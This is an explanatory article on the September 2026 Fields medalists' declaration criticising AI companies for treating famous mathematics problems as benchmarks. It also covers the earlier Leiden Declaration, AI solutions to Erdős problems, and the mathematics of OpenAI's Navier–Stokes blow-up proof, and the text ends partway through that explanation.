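# The Fields Medalists' September 2026 declaration on AI and mathematics

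## What does the declaration say?

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" on 11 September 2026. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics and the people who work in it by treating famous problems as tests of their models. Three days earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians rank among their hardest.

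The declaration is nine paragraphs long and has twenty-five signatories, including Terence Tao. They posted it on a website, Math and AI. Tao (2026) reproduced it with all the names on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *Le Monde* published a French version the same day. On the social network Mastodon, Tao (2026) invited others to sign.

### The basic terms

The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards the Fields Medal every four years to up to four people. The medal honours work that a mathematician did before turning 40 (Attab, 2026, *Revue de Presse RdP du LMA*). The signatories won their medals between 1978 and 2026.

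An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. Answering one usually means finding a proof, a chain of logical steps from statements that mathematicians already accept to the new statement. For example, Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. This claim, known as Fermat's Last Theorem, remained an open problem until Andrew Wiles found a complete proof in 1994.

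In AI research, a benchmark is a task used to measure and compare what models can do, usually a fixed set of questions with known answers. An open problem can also serve as a benchmark, and solving one attracts more publicity because capable people are known to have tried and failed. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* describes AI companies as racing to solve the highest-profile problems for this reason.

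These models are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, including proofs. A company can also run such a model as an agent that works through a task over many steps, trying one approach after another, alone or alongside other agents.

A proof from an LLM may run to many pages, and one wrong step can ruin it. In Lean, a programming language, people or models can write out a theorem and its proof so fully that a computer can check every step. If the computer accepts the file, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in it. The check does not show whether those definitions match what mathematicians meant by the question, or whether anyone understands why the answer is true. 吕 (2026) makes a similar point in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI*, a report on a later quarrel between OpenAI and mathematicians, writing that a formal check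 cannot replace human review of what a proposition means and what it contributes.

### The text in order

The signatories begin by acknowledging that, within a few months, LLMs have become able to solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Two weeks earlier, one of the twenty-five, Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026), had written in *Care for a little more AI?* that the best models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. The signatories object to how the companies use this ability. They write that the companies' push to solve problems as tests of their models "is detrimental" to mathematics and harms mathematicians as a community, and that the goals of the companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". AI researchers use "misalignment" for a system that pursues something other than what its makers or users wanted, whereas the signatories use the term for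 a conflict between companies and a profession.

The declaration then describes what mathematics is for. Mathematicians try to understand the basic structures of shapes, numbers and natural phenomena, and over generations they have built up ideas and methods that modern science and technology depend on. Famous problems have been their "landmarks and lighthouses", and a solution to one was "a certain sign" of new insights. Other mathematicians then spent a long time giving talks about the proof, discussing it and simplifying it until, ideally, it reached a textbook that a graduate or even an undergraduate could follow. Decades or centuries later, some ideas became tools that the whole population uses.

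The signatories give no example, but Fermat's Last Theorem fits. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer proved it for many exponents using what he called ideal numbers. Richard Dedekind later recast these as "ideals", a concept that outlasted Kummer's partial result and now appears in undergraduate algebra courses. Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, described the same slow habit to 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. He said that mathematicians traditionally do not hurry after writing a paper, but think further, improve the work and then explain it in lectures. He found very little of this in recent news of problems solved with LLMs.

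The signatories write that students and ideas are the profession's most precious resources, and that both need time and human contact. Supervisors often suggest problems to develop a student's skills, so the answer is secondary. Ideas spread through talks, private discussions and careful papers that connect them to earlier work.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, agrees with this part in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) and gives an example from his childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This didn't help him prove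 the theorem, but when his teachers reached difference sequences and polynomials years later, he understood them much better for having played with them.

The signatories' argument rests mostly on the claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Conceptual understanding means knowing why a result is true and how it connects to other ideas. A proxy is something that people pursue or measure in place of the thing they want. Exam marks, for example, are a reasonable proxy for learning as long as pupils cannot get the marks without learning. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes a similar problem with proofs in *If math is more than proof* (2026). Once somebody can generate a proof without the understanding, the proof becomes a less useful proxy for it.

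"Tool" and "proxy" are different claims, though the signatories put them in one phrase. If a problem is a tool, people gain understanding by working on it, as the young Gowers did, and they lose that benefit when a machine does the work. If a solved problem is a proxy, its solution is evidence that somebody has understood something new, and solutions from machines make that evidence unreliable. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, an AI proof might give its readers many new ideas even though no student learned anything by finding it.

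The signatories then warn that people who forget what the tool is for may turn it against the goal, and that the ever faster mass production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". They do not define these statements, but they seem to mean results from which mathematicians learn only whether a statement is true. The extreme case would be a Lean proof that a computer has accepted and nobody has read.

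The signatories then complain that solutions often come out in a rush, with no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods and ideas, or cite earlier work by others. They say this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions", but they do not accuse anybody of plagiarism.

The same paragraph introduces the "human transmission chain", the passing of ideas from one mathematician to another through talks, writing and teaching. The medalists write that AI-conceived ideas would "never become fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them and work them into the body of accepted mathematics, and that the chain would then break. The word "willing" implies that they fear a lack of motivation as much as a lack of ability, as when a correct proof is public but nobody wants to spend a year digesting it.

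The signatories then say they expect other scientific and creative professions, and perhaps all of humanity, to face the same difficulty. In many fields, people have trained for years to produce answers or products, and in doing so have gained understanding and learned to ask new questions. AI systems, which build on a vast body of human work, can increasingly supply the answers or products directly, so people may get them without gaining the understanding or learning to ask new questions.

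The medalists close by acknowledging that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study, and that mathematics as a profession will need to adapt. They say that whether the changes help or wreck the field depends largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". They call on mathematicians, the companies and society at large to deal with these issues urgently.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

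The signatories do not number their steps. In logical order, with the kind of claim in brackets after each, the argument runs:

1. Large language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. (Fact)
2. AI companies are pushing to solve such problems as benchmarks. (Fact)
3. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and insight, and solving problems is only a tool and proxy for it. (Value judgement)
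4. Until now, the solution of a famous problem was a certain sign of new insights, which mathematicians then slowly turned into shared knowledge. (Fact, about history)
5. AI solutions often come out in a rush, without a proper write-up, a clear account of the new methods or citations of earlier work. (Fact)
6. The training of students and the spread of ideas take time and depend on human contact. (Fact)
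7. Without mathematicians willing to take them up, AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive, and the transmission chain would be lost. (Prediction)
8. Ever faster mass production of results could destroy the ground in which new ideas grow. (Prediction)
9. In other intellectual work too, AI is separating the product from the understanding and the new questions that people used to gain while making it. (Partly fact, partly prediction)
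10. The decisions of the people who control AI will in large part determine whether it benefits mathematics or destroys it. (Prediction)

The declaration concludes that the goals of AI companies and the mathematical community are severely misaligned and that the companies' push is harming mathematics. It says that mathematicians, companies and society must respond urgently.

The companies' aims (premise 2) and the signatories' view of what mathematics is for (premise 3) imply almost immediately that their goals differ. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, found this too obvious to need a declaration. "Well, of course", he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), adding that these are giant corporations with commercial objectives and that mathematicians never had a reason to expect anything else. But different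 goals don't necessarily cause harm. A bakery and a university have different goals too, and neither suffers from it. To show harm, the signatories also need at least one of the hasty announcements, the broken chain or the ruined ground to be real.

The signatories write in the first paragraph that the companies' push "is" detrimental, but they mostly use "may", "could" and "would" when explaining how. Only their complaint about haste describes a specific harm already under way. It is also the easiest to check, since anyone can look through a company's papers for explanations and citations. The signatories say this harm occurs "often" but give no count or example.

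"Certain sign" probably overstates the history. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map, by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians complained that they learned little from the proof. The argument would still work with the weaker claim that solutions of famous problems usually brought new ideas.

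Evidence cannot settle the claim about the primary goal of mathematics in the same way. Gowers considers it the declaration's main argument, and his doubts about it are perhaps his main reason for not signing. He sees mathematicians on a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thinks it is good that both kinds exist and does not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. He still agrees with the signatories that mathematics is in a crisis. Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher whose reply appeared in Proofs and Prompts alongside Doğan's, is far more hostile to the declaration and rejects its conclusion, but accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding.

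### What the signatories leave out

The medalists name no company. They write that solutions "are announced in a rush", without saying who announces them. But Jean-Marc Manach (2026), in *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens*, presented the text to French readers as a protest against OpenAI's series of solutions. He also reported a statement from the board of the French Mathematical Society that named OpenAI and raised the issue of how much energy its work uses, which the medalists do not mention.

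The medalists also do not name any theorem or mention the Navier–Stokes problem, and they do not claim that any AI proof is wrong. Their argument therefore depends little on whether a company's proof contains an error or whether AI proofs pass every Lean check.

The declaration does not ask anyone to stop applying AI to mathematics, or put any category of problem off limits. A week earlier, Tao had proposed declaring certain categories off limits to AI to protect the ecosystem that trains future mathematicians, as Julien Lausson (2026) reported in *Pour le salut de la discipline*. In August, Duminil-Copin had written that problems with direct and urgent applications would obviously profit from AI, and had asked whether the rest of mathematics needed a rapid spread of AI proofs. The declaration does not make this distinction and discusses mathematical problems in general.

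The September declaration appeals to three audiences but sets no rules and gives none of them a task. By contrast, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), an earlier statement of 2 June that the IMU endorsed, calls explicitly for action. According to the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, it includes steps for individual mathematicians, organisations and governments, and a request that commercial users of AI keep to the standards of academic research. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* stresses the Leiden declaration's objections to companies that use published research without consent and bypass peer review. Haste may partly explain why the September text is different. Tao wrote that the situation was too urgent for a consultation like the one behind the Leiden text, which he regretted.

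The declaration does not call for people to disclose their use of automated tools, or for human authors to take final responsibility for accuracy and citations, although Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University in South Korea, told 정 that it did. He also said, correctly, that it was not an anti-AI declaration. AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, issued detailed rules for the companies on 29 September. 吕 reports that the group opposed testing very hard problems on internal models that outsiders cannot use, and wanted companies to disclose prompts, computing costs and failed attempts.

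The medalists describe their complaint as one of the alignment issues that affect "the whole of society", but they do not mention any danger to human survival. Five days later, forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about that danger. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Ben Green (2026) explained that mathematicians could see for themselves how worrying the speed of AI development was.

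The declaration drew the sharpest comment for leaving out how mathematicians themselves should change. The signatories write only that the profession will need to adapt "in several ways", and list none. Doğan pointed out that departments count papers and citations, that hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists, and that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Lior Pachter, who writes on computational biology, agreed with the medalists about the companies in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), but thought the mathematical community was also misaligned with its own stated goal, since it had not nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration describes. Tao was more specific than the declaration when he spoke at Harvard in mid-November. According to Lausson (2026), in *Les mathématiques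 sont infinies*, he called for a "maths 2.0" in which mathematicians would stop judging one another by the number of problems they solve and look instead at how they do at the blackboard.

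## How had relations between mathematicians and AI companies developed before September 2026?

In 2023 leading AI models struggled with arithmetic. By August 2026 they were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and AI companies were publicising each success. Mathematicians disagreed about how to respond, but more than 2,000 people had signed a joint statement on the subject before the medalists wrote theirs.

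### From competitions to research

The companies first drew public attention for mathematics at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Their models reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025, as Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, recounts in an essay for Boston Review. Olympiad problems are hard, but the people who set them know the answers, whereas nobody knows whether a research question has an answer within reach.

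The companies found a supply of such questions from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them, often with a small cash prize, before he died in 1996. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. The AI labs realised that the list "could effectively be a benchmark", Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

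Amateurs had some of the first successes. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student in his early 20s, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got an LLM to solve Problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The problem was minor, but the solution showed that a model anyone could pay for could answer a question that people had left open.

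Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more systematic. In January its researchers ran the Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature. In May another DeepMind team solved nine of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

On 20 May OpenAI announced a much more significant result, on a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. Most mathematicians believed this conjecture for nearly 80 years.

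OpenAI (2026) reported that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős had conjectured that no such δ exists. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny for any number of points one could draw, since n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n is around 3 × 10²¹, but it grows without limit. The best upper bound, from 1984, is around n^(4/3), so the exact answer remains unknown.

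Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, which create more pairs at distance one. Algebraic number theorists already knew the tools for building such systems but had not expected those tools to matter for points in the plane.

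OpenAI had not trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. It had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, though, and did not say in its announcement how many of the others the model solved. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version. One of them, Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". He and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

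### Why companies wanted these results

In its announcement, OpenAI gave the technical reason that mathematical problems are precise, people can check the proofs, and a long argument works only if every part holds together. This makes a proof hard to fake, because any expert can look for the error. An open problem also has no published answer for a model to repeat, unless a solution has been overlooked, as with Problem 333.

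In February 2026, OpenAI and DeepMind both claimed to have solved most of the ten problems in First Proof, a test designed by a group of prominent mathematicians. According to Harris, the organisers criticised both companies for a lack of transparency, and DeepMind in particular for "undisclosed human guidance" that broke the rules.

Mathematics is also useful for training AI models. Because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, a company can generate vast numbers of problems and give its model feedback on every attempt. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes this strategy and the assumption often behind it, that skill at proving theorems will carry over to general reasoning.

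That assumption also makes a solved problem good publicity. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that the companies' pitch is that they have solved mathematics, the hardest intellectual work there is, and "therefore we can solve everything". Harris thinks the news media treated the May result as a historic breakthrough largely because of the Erdős connection, which he compares to a brand. In his view, DeepMind's March theorem in algebraic geometry was arguably more interesting in itself but drew far less attention.

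In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, Harris connects the publicity to money, describing "a competition to the death" in which the main labs use mathematics to attract investment. At the time, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, were moving towards stock market listings, and observers expected OpenAI to follow. The prize money for solving a major problem would hardly tempt such companies. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and Harris calculates that Google spent more than a million dollars on AI every ten minutes in 2025. He thinks the prestige attracts them because it brings in far larger sums from investors.

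Harris is a critic of the companies and is inferring their motives. OpenAI says it wants better mathematical reasoning because it will help with biology, engineering and AI research. Both explanations could be true, since investors would also pay for a model that could do those things. The medalists' premise that companies use open problems as benchmarks does not depend on Harris, because OpenAI wrote in May that it had run the model on Erdős's problems to test whether AI could contribute to frontier research.

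Some mathematicians feared that the publicity would cost them funding. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, pointed to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

### The Leiden Declaration

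Both men had helped to write the profession's first joint response. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries attended a week-long workshop on mechanisation and mathematical research at Leiden University's Lorentz Center. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen of them, led by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, then spent eight months drafting a declaration and consulting colleagues.

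The drafters' relations with AI ranged from avoiding it completely to working with AI companies. Ochigame told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text. Harris writes that the passages on industry were a compromise, but that everyone agreed mathematicians should not help develop technology for war, oppression, mass surveillance or undermining democracy.

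The Leiden Declaration names five threats:

1. AI produces plausible proofs, including formal ones, that may be wrong, and reviewers cannot keep up with them.
2. Models draw on published mathematics without citing it properly, and companies often obtained the data by exploiting licences or breaking copyright.
3. Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. Researchers who lack access to the tools, or refuse to use them, would lose out.
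4. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They also present specific mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning.
5. Mathematicians may lose control of their own research agenda, as questions that suit automation push out deeper ones. Broader understanding of the field could disappear for good.

Eleven recommendations are for individual mathematicians, who should disclose their tools in a section of each paper and remain responsible for its correctness and citations. They should look for the sources behind an AI-assisted result, and say so when they cannot trace them. They should also consider whether a small or non-proprietary system would do, even if it takes longer.

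Eight more recommendations are for mathematical organisations and research funders. These include insisting on peer review, supporting public laboratories that are independent of industry, and providing lawyers for academics negotiating with companies. Organisations might also require a human description of the central arguments in an automated proof. Governments get four: strengthen authors' legal rights, regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing infrastructure, and "don't believe the hype".

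The request to companies is the weakest part. The drafters admit that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. They ask that collaborations between mathematicians and industry keep to academic standards, and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy. Read literally, these requests do not cover a company that runs its own model on an open problem and posts the answer, roughly what OpenAI had done two weeks earlier. Ochigame clearly had that result in mind, and said in the press release that Harris published on his blog, Silicon Reckoner (2026), that it raised worries about closed access, inadequate attribution and a lack of transparency about methods.

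Christoph Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, wrote in a column on the union's endorsement, which Gizmodo quoted, that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. One critic, Bachman, objected in *The Leiden Declaration* that complaints about attribution risk putting individual credit ahead of progress, when proven mathematics belongs to all of humanity.

The Leiden Declaration had just over 130 signatories when it appeared on 2 June. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, counted more than 2,100 by 11 June, including Tao and Peter Scholze, who both signed the medalists' declaration three months later. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,440. The medalists' declaration passed 7,000 in its first week, according to Proofs and Prompts.

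| | Leiden Declaration | September declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 pages | Nine paragraphs |
| Authors | 16 researchers from several disciplines | 25 Fields medalists |
| Preparation | A week-long workshop and eight months of drafting and consultation | About a week of discussion among the signatories |
| Requests | 23 recommendations and an appeal to industry | A general call to address the issues urgently |
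| View of AI's ability | Warns of false proofs and inflated claims | Accepts that LLMs can solve major problems |
| Concerns beyond mathematics | Copyright, war, surveillance, the environment | Intellectual work in general |

The Leiden drafters are more political than the medalists but less worried about mathematics itself. They write that mathematicians "have a choice" about whether and how to adopt AI, whereas the medalists leave the outcome largely to the people who control the technology. The two groups differ most over AI proofs. The first worry on the Leiden list in June was that these proofs might be wrong, while the medalists in September were worried about correct ones.

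Otherwise the texts overlap a good deal. The Leiden text includes the medalists' complaints about haste, missing citations and benchmarks, in more detail. One signatory praised the Leiden text for saying that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy", a phrase from the September declaration.

### Divisions over the summer

Another result came in July, when a mathematician at Anthropic tweeted that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is roughly that if a map made of polynomials passes a simple test, another polynomial map can undo it.

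The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, met in Philadelphia in July 2026. On 23 July Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received a Fields Medal there and announced within hours that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and that he wanted to direct people into AI safety. One professor called his departure "a dick move" when speaking anonymously to Coda Story.

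Yu Deng, who received a medal at the same congress, expected AI to help mathematicians by handling technical details while they came up with new theories. Seven weeks later, he still signed the September declaration, which expressed alarm about AI companies.

Tao's public lecture the next day came closest to the argument of the September text. He said mathematicians have many goals, which had long been "aligned" because solving a hard problem also brought understanding and helped build a community. Now that AI can pursue one goal at the expense of the others, he said, mathematicians have to say which they value. He thought they were very close to having a major result that a computer had verified and no human could explain. Tao used AI in his own research and had appeared in an OpenAI video in May. He expected the tools to improve and advised colleagues to plan for it.

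Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the congress. Many were fairly optimistic, at least about the near future, and mostly used AI to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said colleagues felt less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems, and that people early in their careers were more anxious. Harris, who also attended, told Coda Story that resistance to any use of AI in mathematics was growing, especially among the young.

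On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, an unreleased model. One was a proof that a nonsofic group exists. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and reverse, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov had in effect asked in 1999 whether every group is sofic. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that OpenAI published the results alongside a statement on its "responsibility to the mathematical community", which acknowledged concerns about attribution and about who answers for errors.

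Some mathematicians were dissatisfied with the statement. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, was shocked by the nonsofic proof and then angry. In *Mathematicians need to act*, she urged colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York went further, arguing that mathematicians should not use AI at all and should use their intellectual authority to oppose its development.

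Chu and Tsimerman both thought AI threatened the profession as it existed, but Chu called for a boycott and Tsimerman took a job at OpenAI. The dispute was therefore partly about whether mathematicians could influence the companies better from inside or outside. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto and a colleague had organised a petition to boycott the Philadelphia congress over the war in Iran, growing authoritarianism in the United States and the risks to visiting academics. More than 2,600 people signed, which Varma took as evidence that mathematicians could also resist the AI companies from outside. Others were still willing to talk to the companies, and about 40 top mathematicians went to OpenAI's offices for an off-the-record meeting about the future of their profession, according to Schneier in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*.

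## What did OpenAI announce on 8 September, and did it prompt the declaration?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had published results on closely related equations, and Buckmaster had complained publicly about OpenAI's conduct. The medalists' declaration came three days after OpenAI's announcement and mentioned none of these events.

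### The equations and the prize problem

The equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, and p is its pressure. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it.

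- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the change in a parcel's velocity because it moves to a place where the flow is different. Water speeds up in this way when it enters a narrower pipe. The velocity appears twice, so doubling it quadruples the term, which is the main source of difficulty.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- νΔu is friction within the fluid. The number ν is the viscosity, which is higher for honey than for water. Friction pulls the velocity at each point towards the average around it, and so smooths the flow.
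- f is any external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.
- ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid leaves any region as enters it. According to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), this rules out simple breakdowns in which the fluid compresses.

A function is smooth if one can differentiate it any number of times. The prize problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, or singularity, in which some part of the fluid reaches infinite speed in finite time. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but could not show that they stay smooth. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so in a blow-up the equations fail to describe the fluid. A blow-up has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium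 Prize Problems* explains.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. He listed four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What one must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever |
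| B | A box whose opposite faces join up | None | Every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Infinite space | Any smooth force | For some smooth initial flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | A box whose opposite faces join up | Any smooth force | For some smooth initial flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

In infinite space the initial flow and the force must also fade quickly with distance, and the energy of the solution must stay bounded.

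OpenAI proved C and D. Its theorem holds for every positive viscosity, with a fluid that starts at rest and a force that acts only in a limited region for a limited time. A and C could both be true, because C allows an external force and A does not. OpenAI's proof therefore does not show that a fluid can blow up without an external force.

The force is essential to this example because a fluid at rest stays at rest without one. But the force stays finite even at the moment of blow-up, and a finite force acting for a finite time would give an isolated parcel of fluid only a finite speed. The rest of the acceleration must come from the pressure and the fluid's own motion.

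According to Scientific American, most experts write the problem without the force because they assume it makes no difference to whether a blow-up occurs. Fefferman, who put the force into the official statement, evidently did not consider OpenAI's use of it a loophole. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

### The forcing approach

Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University and Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences had spent several years developing ways to use the force as a mathematical tool. Their approach was unusual because it didn't rely on computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had simulated a likely blow-up in a cylinder for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term. Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved a blow-up of this kind with the help of rigorous computer calculations, and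 similar methods came to dominate the field. Martínez-Zoroa developed techniques that needed no computer in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised.

Any forced construction starts from a rearrangement of the first equation:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Any incompressible flow and pressure satisfy the equation if the force is defined as the right side. But if the flow blows up, the force usually does too, and the example proves nothing. The hard part is finding a flow in which the terms on the right become infinite but cancel so exactly that their sum stays smooth.

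Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa do this with an infinite series of ripples, which they call layers. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, explain the method for a two-dimensional fluid whose temperature varies from place to place:

1. Start with a smooth but unstable arrangement, such as cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid.
2. Add a temperature ripple with a tiny height and a very short wavelength. Its steepness is roughly its height times its frequency, so a ripple with a height of 1/1,000 and a frequency of 1,000,000 has a steepness of about 1,000.
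3. Let the instability amplify the ripple. Where fluid moves up, it carries warmth into colder surroundings, and buoyancy pushes it up further.
4. Cancel the swirling motion that the ripple has produced, which would disturb the next step, but keep its steep temperature differences.
5. Use these temperature differences to amplify a second ripple, with a much shorter wavelength, and continue in the same way.
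6. Make the stages shorter and shorter, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. The temperature stays bounded, but its steepness becomes infinite.
7. Put the errors into the force. A ripple that occupies only a small region does not satisfy the equations exactly, and the force makes up the difference.

The last step was the obstacle because differentiating a ripple multiplies its size by its frequency, so tiny errors can become enormous after a few derivatives. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blow-up for the Euler equations, but with a rough force. In its paper on the Euler equations, OpenAI describes that force as having a first derivative and a little more, whereas a smooth force has infinitely many derivatives.

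The remedy is to correct each new ripple more accurately than the last, so that the sum of the errors stays finite after any number of derivatives. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2024), in *Finite time singularities of smooth solutions for the 2D incompressible porous media*, did this for fluid seeping through a porous material, with a force that was smooth in space. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, made the force smooth in time as well. Alpöge and Buckmaster then did the same for the Boussinesq equations in the example above and for the three-dimensional Euler equations. They write that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve the main credit for the strategy.

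Viscosity, which damps short ripples most strongly, was still missing. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had obtained a blow-up with friction much weaker than real viscosity. After Alpöge and Buckmaster published, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on Tao's blog What's new, described a forced blow-up of the full Navier–Stokes equations as very feasible in the near future, but OpenAI already had one.

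### The proof

OpenAI's 165-page *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* centres on a spinning column of fluid. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes up and down along it, making room for more to arrive. As the fluid moves inward it spins faster, like a skater pulling in her arms. Viscosity removes some of the spin, but not enough to stop the speed from growing.

The fluid's speed can become infinite without infinite energy because the column shrinks as it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). Here h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, so the column becomes more slender over time. If the tiny h is ignored, then when τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the column becomes about 100 times smaller in every direction and its fluid moves about 100 times faster. Its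 volume falls by a factor of about a million while the energy per unit volume rises by a factor of about 10,000, so its total energy falls by a factor of about 100.

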